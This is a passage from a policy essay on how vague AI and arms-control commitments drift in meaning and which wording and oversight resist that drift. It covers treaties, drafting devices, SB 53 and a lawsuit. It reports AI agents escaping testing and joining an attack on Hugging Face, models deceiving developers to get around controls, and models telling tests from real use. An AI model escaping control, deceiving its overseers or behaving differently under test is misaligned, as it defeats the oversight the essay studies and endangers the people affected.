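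The US government also still relies on secret legal opinions. The ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026) reports a ruling in a lawsuit that the organisation helped to bring. On 30 September, a federal judge in New York found that the Department of Defense had treated a secret opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel as its "effective law and policy" on the strikes against alleged drug boats. He ordered the government to show him the opinion so that he could decide whether to release it. The United States has claimed self-defence in public but kept its detailed legal reasoning secret, which makes self-defence less open than the table suggests.

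A change of government also reverses a reading only if the new leaders want it to. Obama discarded his predecessor's interpretations of the law on interrogation, but five years later his administration relied on the "unwilling or unable" formula in Syria. Trump's rewrite of the directive on autonomous weapons could loosen the requirement for human judgment as easily as tighten it.

The torture case also suggests that a looser reading of an AI commitment will be easier to reverse if that reading is written down. Critics could quote the 2002 opinion, and later officials in the same office could withdraw it. If an army's view of human control exists only in its consoles and training, or a company's view of "acceptable" risk only in a series of release decisions, there may be no document to leak, quote or withdraw.

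## Which wording resists drift?

Precise wording also gives critics something to quote against a looser reading. But it takes work to draft and can put governments off signing, so drafters have to decide where it is worth using.

### What rules and standards cost

Kaplow treats the choice between rules and standards as largely a question of cost. Rules usually cost more to create because someone has to work out beforehand what they should require. Standards usually cost more to use because everyone who acts under one, and any judge who later looks at the case, must work out what it requires.

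Suppose a defence ministry needs 1,000 hours to write a rule for one type of drone, and commanders then need one hour per mission to apply it. A standard takes 100 hours to write, but ten hours per mission to apply. After 100 missions, each has taken 1,100 hours, and from then on the rule takes less time in total. If the ministry replaces the drone after 40 missions, the rule has taken 1,040 hours and the standard 500. Standards therefore have an advantage when technology changes quickly.

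This calculation assumes that the commanders spend the ten hours. If nobody reviews how they interpret the standard, they can spend ten minutes and declare the result appropriate. The standard then takes them little effort to apply, but it no longer restrains them much. So the case for a rule is stronger when a powerful actor interprets its own commitment. AI commitments combine fast-changing technology with powerful interpreters, so neither a rule nor a standard is obviously right for them.

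Kaplow also distinguishes when a decision is made from how detailed it is. A simple rule often forbids some harmless acts and allows some harmful ones. Drafters can reduce these errors by writing a more detailed rule, with one limit for ships at sea and another for cities, instead of leaving everything to later judgment. This weakens the argument that the Pentagon needs the word "appropriate" because no single limit would suit all its weapons.

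### Do governments follow firm wording more closely?

Whether precise wording resists drift better is hard to test, because negotiators tend to use vague words for the demands governments like least. If governments obey the precise clauses more often, the reason may be that those clauses required less. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) examines a text that largely avoids this problem.

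In 1991, fifty people from 35 countries met in Paris for three days to discuss national human rights institutions, the public agencies that investigate abuses and advise governments. Four of them drafted principles behind the scenes, and the meeting adopted them on the last day without debate. Governments had almost no chance to weaken the parts they disliked. Some of the wording was accidental, since the drafters knew little about Latin American ombudsmen and worded powers typical of those offices weakly or left them out. The UN General Assembly endorsed the non-binding Paris Principles unchanged in 1993.

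Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards each of 107 countries had given its institution. The Principles word eight of these firmly (precisely and without options or conditions), word nine flexibly, and omit five. Among countries that set up an institution after the Paris meeting, the estimated chance of including a safeguard was 74 per cent if the Principles worded it firmly and 55 per cent if they omitted it. Flexible wording had no detectable effect compared with omission.

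A comparison with institutions founded before the meeting gave a more worrying result:

| Chance that an institution has the safeguard | Founded before Paris | Founded after Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Firm wording, democracies | 65% | 76% |
| Firm wording, authoritarian states | 65% | 81% |
| Flexible wording, democracies | 65% | 64% |
| Flexible wording, authoritarian states | 64% | 44% |

Authoritarian governments seem to have adopted the safeguards that the Principles clearly required, but fewer of the others. Linos and Pegram call this comparison tentative because the two sets of figures cover different countries. Experts they surveyed also rated the firmly worded safeguards as slightly more important, which might explain part of the difference. They counted the powers that governments wrote into agencies' founding documents, not what the agencies could do in practice, so a government could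 adopt every safeguard on paper and still ignore its agency.

The result matters for AI commitments because many mix the two kinds of wording. A company under similar pressure would publish every report its safety framework clearly requires, but put less effort into keeping risk "acceptable".

### Evidence that precision matters less

Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, found a weaker effect. He studied how far warring states complied with treaties on matters such as prisoners, and how closely each side's conduct followed its enemy's. Koremenos and Hong (2012), in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, quote his finding that the clarity of the law affected how closely each side followed the other when at least one had not ratified the treaty, but had no discernible effect when both had.

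This can fit with the Paris result, because the Paris Principles are not binding either. Wording may matter most when an actor has no formal obligation that others can hold it to. Most AI commitments create no such obligation, though neither study looked at AI or at whether interpretations changed over time.

Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, a draft of a later book, suggests another reason some rules hold better than others. Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. A soldier cannot use poison gas unless commanders supply it, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian. By the same reasoning, a company's promise about which models it trains is easier to keep than an army's promise about how carefully its operators check their targets, because the first depends on a few executives and the second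 on thousands of operators.

Köppel and Sprinz (2019), in *Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?*, compared agreements on pollution in European rivers from 1990 to 2007. Water quality improved most under binding agreements with precise obligations and strong provisions for monitoring and settling disputes. But the study grouped these features together, so it can't show the effect of precision alone.

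### Two precise bans

The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It defines blindness as vision worse than 20/200 on an eye chart, measured with both eyes. No war since then has involved widespread use of such weapons.

But the protocol required little. It allows lasers that temporarily dazzle people, and it does not cover incidental blindness when soldiers aim a laser at enemy optics. Few armies had blinding weapons to give up. The ban's weak point is the word "designed", because a government can build a laser strong enough to blind people and say it was designed to destroy cameras.

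The 1997 landmine treaty required much more of its parties, who promised never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. The treaty defines these as mines designed to go off when a person touches or comes near them. The parties still disagree about anti-vehicle mines with fuses so sensitive that a person can set them off. But the definition leaves almost no room for argument in clear cases, and most parties have complied.

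In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the threat from Russia. They could not plausibly have argued that the treaty allowed a minefield along the Russian border, so they had to explain their reasons to the other parties and wait six months before they could lay mines. If they had promised only "appropriate restraint" in using mines, they could have laid them without leaving.

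The treaty also delays the withdrawal of a party at war until the fighting ends. Ukraine therefore announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The text does not provide for suspension, and other parties objected.

The treaty's precise wording made these governments say openly that they no longer wanted to be bound, but it did not keep them bound. The drawback is that the five states that left no longer have any duty under the treaty to avoid these mines, although the CCW's looser rules on landmines still apply to them. Under a vaguer treaty, they might have kept to some limits in order to look compliant.

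### Drafting devices and their gaps

Several AI texts already contain wording that makes reinterpretation or retreat harder. Each example below has a gap.

| Device | Example | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| A stated purpose | Directive 3000.09 aims to reduce "unintended engagements" | It aims to reduce them only "to acceptable levels", which the Department sets |
| Numbers and defined terms | Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute | Its author can delete a number, as Google DeepMind did with "2x" |
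| A list of what never counts as compliance | OpenAI's amended Pentagon contract rules out deliberate surveillance through bought personal data | A lawyer can argue that a thousand separate searches are not surveillance |
| Limits on area, time and target | Under the directive, a weapon must keep to a time and area that match the commander's intentions | The commander may intend six hours and 8,000 square kilometres |
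| A named decision-maker | Three specified officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development, and three before fielding | They apply vague criteria, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review |
| A fixed date for any law referred to | OpenAI's contract cites the directive of 25 January 2023 | The date appears in the clause on testing, not the one on human control |
| No exception tied to rivals' conduct | Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause applied even if a rival released a similar model | Anthropic added an exception in 2024 and dropped the promise in 2026 |
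| A higher bar for loosening than for tightening | OpenAI must confirm that risks have changed, and announce it, before it relaxes safeguards in response to a rival | OpenAI decides whether it has met these conditions |

A commitment resists drift better when it combines a numerical minimum with a stated purpose. The purpose guides people when the number stops making sense, and the minimum keeps the actor from claiming that almost any conduct serves the purpose. Neither helps much if the actor can rewrite the text quickly, so the commitment should also be harder to loosen than to tighten. Loosening it could require a waiting period, a published reason or the consent of someone outside the organisation.

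Drafters can also require the actor to put its own interpretation in writing. Liivoja compares the American principles on military AI, which call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with the British ones, which call for "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised". Under the British wording, somebody has to define those means, and critics can then compare later practice with the definition.

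Britain has also turned one of its vaguest principles into a procedure. Under a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, staff must identify everyone an AI system affects, including the targets of attacks, and assess its effect on each group. The ministry calls this "human-centricity". One of the international summits on military AI endorsed the same idea without explaining it. Liivoja advises negotiators not to put such labels into a treaty without defining them.

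### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, proposed a mixture of bans and limits for autonomous weapons in 2021. It would ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. For the rest, it proposed four kinds of limits:

- on the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature;
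- on how long, over what area and on what scale a weapon operates;
- on the situations in which armies use it, for example only where no civilians are present;
- on how people and the machine work together, so that an operator can supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off.

The American directive could allow the drone to attack any armoured vehicle for six hours across a region with several towns, if senior officials had approved the mission. The Red Cross proposal would almost certainly prohibit the mission because of its duration, its area and the civilians in the towns. The proposal's ban on targeting people might not apply, because the drone targets vehicles, even though they have crews.

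The proposal leaves the figures for time and area to negotiators. It also relies on predictability, which has no agreed meaning. Liivoja found that none of the seven sets of military AI principles he compared lists predictability, although diplomats in Geneva often mention it. An army could call a drone predictable because it hits what it recognises as a tank 95 per cent of the time, even if its commander does not know which tanks it will find or who will be standing next to them.

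### One sentence rewritten, then attacked

The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A stricter clause might read:

- Purpose: before a weapon attacks, a person must be able to discover that the system has chosen the wrong target, and prevent the attack.
- Minimum: for every attack that could kill or injure people, a named operator must confirm each target from a source independent of the weapon's software and be able to call the attack off. Each approval covers at most four square kilometres and 30 minutes.
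- Exclusions: the following never count as human judgment: approving a target only because the system proposed it, approving several targets with one action, choices that engineers made when designing the weapon, and a stop button that nobody is in a position to use.

This clause would forbid the drone from attacking any tank of a certain model unless an operator confirmed each one. The directive allows such unconfirmed attacks with senior approval. Defence against incoming missiles would need a separate clause.

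In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) suggests that a weapon's controls could require users to check other sources for nearby civilians before they can approve an autonomous attack. He argues that following a checklist, or having "a kill-switch that you'll never touch", is not enough. His main proposal is to replace "meaningful" human control with "mindful" control, which he considers more precise and measurable. But an army could call a 20-second review "mindful" as easily as "meaningful", so his example of a required check is more useful than the new adjective.

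A determined interpreter could still get around much of the clause. The army might buy a second recognition program that analyses the same camera images, and count its agreement as an independent source. An operator could keep the drone searching for targets for six hours by approving twelve successive 30-minute periods and moving the permitted area each time. A lawyer could classify lorries as equipment and assume that nobody is inside. Because the clause sets no minimum review time, an operator could approve 80 targets an hour, glancing at a map each time so that the system's proposal was never the *only* reason.

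Listing four things that do not count as judgment also lets a lawyer argue that everything else does. Drafters can add that the list is incomplete and that readers must interpret it in light of the rule's purpose, but that turns part of the rule back into a standard.

Drafters can also close some of the gaps directly by defining an independent source as a different sensor or a human observer, and by counting consecutive approvals as one attack. Each repair makes the clause longer and adds new terms to dispute, and no wording can make an operator think. The stated purpose helps because people can test whether it is being met. An army could insert false targets into exercises and count how many its operators catch. If the second program almost never exposes the first one's mistakes, it does not serve the purpose, even if the army calls it independent.

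The clause is still an improvement because evading it takes visible steps. Someone has to buy the second program, and twelve approvals in a row will appear in the log. Under the word "appropriate", the army could do all this without explaining anything.

### The case against precision

Precise wording can go out of date. A figure of four square kilometres might suit one drone but make little sense for its successor. When a rule no longer fits, its author has a good reason to reopen the text, as Anthropic did with its fixed tests in 2024.

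Tentative evidence from Paris suggests that making some clauses precise can also weaken the others. Linos and Pegram note that a text would avoid this if it gave all the important safeguards equal emphasis, even if it worded them all weakly. A drafter who can make only two of ten safeguards precise should choose the two that matter most, since the actor may neglect the rest. But negotiators often reserve firm language for whatever is easiest to accept.

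Liivoja suspects that nobody can write a general statement on human involvement that is more specific than the existing ones and still valid for every AI system, because the involvement the law requires depends on what the system can do and where it operates. This is a good argument against one detailed rule for all military AI, but a weaker one against separate rules for loitering munitions, missile defences and software that proposes targets.

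Finally, precise terms may lead fewer countries to sign. In a random sample of 234 international agreements, Koremenos and Hong found that 39 per cent of those on human rights were vague to some degree, compared with 2 per cent of those on economics. They argue that vagueness is often sensible. If one country bans work by children under 18 and another only by those under 15, both are still better off with a vague ban on child labour than with none. But if two nuclear powers agree merely to "reduce" their missiles, the one that cuts more may end up worse off than if it had signed nothing.

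Many AI commitments resemble the missile example more than the child labour one. A company that pauses while its rivals read "responsible" loosely may lose its lead, and an army that checks every target may fear that a less careful enemy will shoot first. On this reasoning, these actors need precise terms so that each knows what the others have promised, but the same fears make them reluctant to agree to such terms. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the CCW's review conference in November had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

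Vague treaties often give an international body the authority to settle disputes, so each party does not decide for itself what the terms mean. Most AI commitments lack such a provision. In related research that Koremenos and Hong cite, the less precise an agreement was, the more likely it was to grant this authority.

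## Which oversight keeps a commitment's meaning in place?

Negotiators who can't agree on precise terms can still let someone else decide what the vague ones mean. Few AI commitments name anyone to do this, so lawmakers, courts and outside researchers have had to supply the oversight. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's three conditions for accountability: outsiders can observe what an actor does, a competent body can make the actor explain it, and that body can impose consequences. Most oversight of AI commitments only partly meets the first condition and seldom meets the other two.

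### Making changes visible

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature (2025), these companies must write, implement and comply with a safety framework, and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification" to the framework, they must publish a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define this term, so each company first decides for itself which changes are material. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

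New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It largely follows California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report a serious incident. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

In the European Union, developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months and attach a changelog to each update, stating how and why the framework changed. They must also send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

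Zhu found that companies' own accounts omit many of their changes, and he thinks these duties require the wrong document. He proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and say whether it tightens or loosens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text.

The changelog for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company also publishes to meet legal requirements, illustrates the difference. In the March 2026 entry, Anthropic says it revised its risk tiers in four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". A reader learns where the change is and why the company made it, but not whether any tier became harder to reach. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site, so the reader can't compare the texts either. His proposal would have required Anthropic to state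 the direction of each change in the changelog.

Reasons still matter, because without them nobody can tell whether a revision reflects something the company learned or just weakens the commitment. But a company can honestly explain a revision as a whole even when one of its sixty changes is unrelated to the explanation. A list of the changes lets readers see which ones still need a reason.

A company making such a list could often choose the more flattering label, because 54 of the 306 changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced loosened a commitment in one respect and tightened it in another. A marked-up copy would not be enough either, because it does not show whether an edit tightens or loosens a commitment. Anthropic did not state this anywhere for two of the five material changes in the marked-up copy that Zhu traced.

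### Giving someone else the last word

A list of changes to a commitment's wording does not help when a company keeps the words but interprets them differently. Someone outside the company has to be able to reject its interpretation. The outside experts who review some of Anthropic's Risk Reports can criticise its interpretation, but they cannot overrule its executives. Boards and trusts can overrule executives, though they depend on those executives for much of their information.

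An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that the bill's supporters dropped this requirement to address opponents' concerns.

Medical regulators have more power. Rost rates the accountability of AI medical devices in the United States as strong, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, collects reports of harm afterwards, and can withdraw its authorisation. If a device will change after approval, the manufacturer can agree a plan with the FDA in advance for which changes it may make. A safety framework could work the same way. A company could adjust its safety margins within an agreed range, but would need consent to go outside it.

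By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, about three quarters of them in radiology, so an American hospital's scan-reading software would probably need FDA approval. But that approval doesn't cover how long doctors spend checking the software's output, so a hospital's reviews could still shrink from ten minutes to ten seconds without the manufacturer changing anything. The FDA had also not yet authorised any device based on generative AI, and its success with simpler systems may not carry over to such devices. Rost made these ratings alone and presents the results as hypotheses for others to test.

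Courts can also interpret a promise, if someone has grounds to sue. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

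OpenAI has not conceded that it misled anyone. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), its spokesperson says the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He adds that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

If the case reaches judgment, a court may have to decide what those assurances would have meant to the public, regardless of what OpenAI's managers understood by them. Such a ruling would provide an outside correction that voluntary commitments usually lack. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The fines he seeks are much smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation and fined both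 OpenAI entities, the fines would total only $400,000, though the court might count violations differently.

The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. In the autumn, Bonta's office also said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). The office does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 by early December.

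Bonta had bargained with OpenAI before, over its restructuring. In October 2025, his office announced concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). Thirteen months later, he alleged that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. "Prioritized" is as open to interpretation as "responsible", and the two sides may never have agreed on what it required.

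### Seeing what people actually do

Even an independent interpreter needs to know how people apply a commitment from day to day. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). But California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines the term narrowly. The definition includes losing control of a model if this causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that escapes from a test and hurts nobody may not count, so many of OpenAI's 80 incidents might never have reached the state if investigators had not asked.

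Companies may also redact trade secrets from their reports if they explain why, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The state office that receives the reports may not pass trade secrets on to legislators.

SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers from their company's models, and the attorney general must publish yearly summaries of whistleblowers' reports. Employees see routines that no inspector sees. But people report what seems wrong to them, and a routine that loosens gradually comes to seem normal. At the hospital, a doctor who returned after two years away would be more likely to complain about ten-second reviews than a colleague whose own reviews had become a little faster each month.

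Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty begins while the state is still studying or developing the weapon, so lawyers can raise objections before anyone uses it. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

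The protocol does not require governments to publish these reviews, and many governments are not known to carry them out regularly. Lawyers also debate whether the duty covers software that only proposes targets. A review also depends on assumptions about how people will use the weapon. If lawyers approve a system because operators are supposed to spend two minutes on each target, the approval will not show that operators now spend 45 seconds. Governments could require a new review when the way people use a weapon changes substantially, as the US directive does when the weapon itself changes.

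Software can log how long an operator looks at a target, which other sources the operator checks, and whether the operator approves the target. Suppose that over a year the typical review in one unit falls from 120 seconds to 45, and the share of targets that operators reject falls from 8 per cent to 1. The software may have improved, or the operators may be checking less carefully, and exercises with planted false targets would show which.

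Such checks should measure different things depending on what the human is there to do. Bode wants states to specify those goals first and assign each one to specific people, from a system's designers to the officer who approves a strike. If the officer is there to catch mistakes, the log should record how many get through, but a signature might be enough if the officer is there only to take responsibility.

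She also wants armed forces to map where working with a machine helps or limits human judgment, and to track which way the balance is moving. States would then decide openly what balance they accept, perhaps with different thresholds for different levels of risk. Finally, she wants them to apply research on how people work with computers in other safety-critical fields. These steps would make drift easier to notice, and policymakers would have to choose a standard instead of accepting whatever results from the equipment they use. But none of her four proposals provides for an outside inspector, so an army could carry them all out and still be left to assess its own conduct.

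Armies' strongest reason to resist inspection is that an enemy could exploit details such as how crews have six seconds to react or rely on a particular sensor. This justifies withholding those details from the public, but inspectors with security clearance could still see the logs, and a legislative committee could receive yearly totals in private. Neither could inform other governments, so this oversight would help a country control its own army without helping other countries object.

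### Objecting before silence counts

Governments have reason to object early, because silence about a known practice can count as acquiescence. A government can also declare in advance that it does not accept readings that others keep secret. The Non-Aligned Movement similarly issued a general rejection of any reinterpretation of Article 51, which covers self-defence. A protest against a specific practice carries more weight than these general statements, because it identifies the reading that the government rejects.

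Governments can object to a company's conduct too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 US states jointly demanded explanations from OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. The states had known little about the test arrangements, so they could hardly have objected sooner.

Competitors often know enough to recognise when a rival has weakened a safeguard, but the rival's example gives them an excuse to weaken their own. Employees can object earlier than anyone else, though at some risk to their careers. Legislators have more power because they control budgets and can change the law. A committee that asked the Pentagon every year for the results of its senior reviews of autonomous weapons would build the dated record that is missing today, whereas a single hearing after an accident would not.

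### One missing number

xAI's revision of its framework can be used to compare these mechanisms. In the December 2025 version, the criterion for deploying a system was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. The 30 June 2026 version replaced this number with unspecified "systemic risk acceptance criteria" that include a security margin. Zhu found no published account of the revision.

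The old limit was lenient, since a model could lie in 49 per cent of the tests and still pass, and xAI may now apply a stricter one. But if its next model lied in 55 per cent of the tests, managers could call that result acceptable and still comply with the framework as worded in July, whereas releasing the model in May would have violated it.

| Mechanism | What it would catch | When |
|---|---|---|
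| List of changes with directions | The missing number, marked as a loosening | 30 June, if published with the new text |
| EU Code, whose safety chapter xAI signed | The AI Office gets the new text and a changelog, which might not mention the number | By 7 July |
| SB 53's justification | The reason for the revision, though perhaps not for this change | By 30 July, if the revision is "material" |
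| Outside comparison of versions | The missing number | Whenever someone compares them |
| Audit against the current text | Nothing, because the model complies | At any time |
| Whistleblower | The 55 per cent result, and any objections that managers overruled | Before release, if someone speaks up early |
| Incident report | Harm that meets the legal definition | Up to 15 days after the company discovers it |
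| Lawsuit | Public statements that misled people | Months or years later |

An audit would be the easiest of these to misread. Auditors who receive only the current framework would judge xAI against the weaker promise and truthfully report that xAI had kept it. They also need the earlier versions and the test results for earlier models. The Midas Project already logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, but it cannot see how companies apply those policies.

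Zhu's finding also raises the question of whether xAI owed the public a justification by 30 July. He counted 44 material changes in the revised framework, 24 of which weakened, removed or moved a commitment. It would be hard to argue that the framework had not changed materially, although his definition of "material" is not the legal one. He may also have missed an explanation that xAI published.

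### When vague promises are safer

SB 53 makes large developers comply with frameworks they write themselves, so it can penalise a developer for making a more precise promise. Suppose two companies each release a model that lies in 55 per cent of tests. The company that promised to stay below 50 per cent has broken the law and could be fined up to $1 million, while the one that promised "acceptable" honesty probably has not broken it. The first company's lawyers then have a good reason to suggest deleting the number at the next annual review.

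There is no sign yet that the law has had this effect in general. In the revisions Zhu traced from before SB 53 took effect, 78 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them, compared with 72 per cent in later revisions. But each group contains only six revisions, and companies may respond more strongly once California starts to impose fines.

Lawmakers could weaken the incentive by setting minimum thresholds themselves, or by requiring a company to keep its old threshold until it publishes an equally measurable replacement. Setting minimum thresholds would take expertise that regulators often have to borrow from the companies. Test results are also becoming harder to interpret. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected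 before release. Rost argues that disclosure helps less as the gap between systems and their overseers widens. A court could reveal how a simple sentencing tool works by overriding a trade secret, but even full access to an advanced model may not show how it will behave.

Noticing that a standard has changed takes less expertise than judging whether the new one is safe. An official can see that a limit has disappeared, or that a safety margin has fallen from 60 points to 15, without understanding why a model lies. The official can then ask for the reasons and bring in specialists to assess them.

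Officials can also let disclosure become a formality, much as American judges came to accept employers' complaints procedures without asking whether they worked. If a regulator checks only that a justification arrived within 30 days, companies will learn to write justifications just to meet the deadline. The regulator could instead pick a few changes in wording each year and ask which models the company released under the new wording but would have held back under the old.
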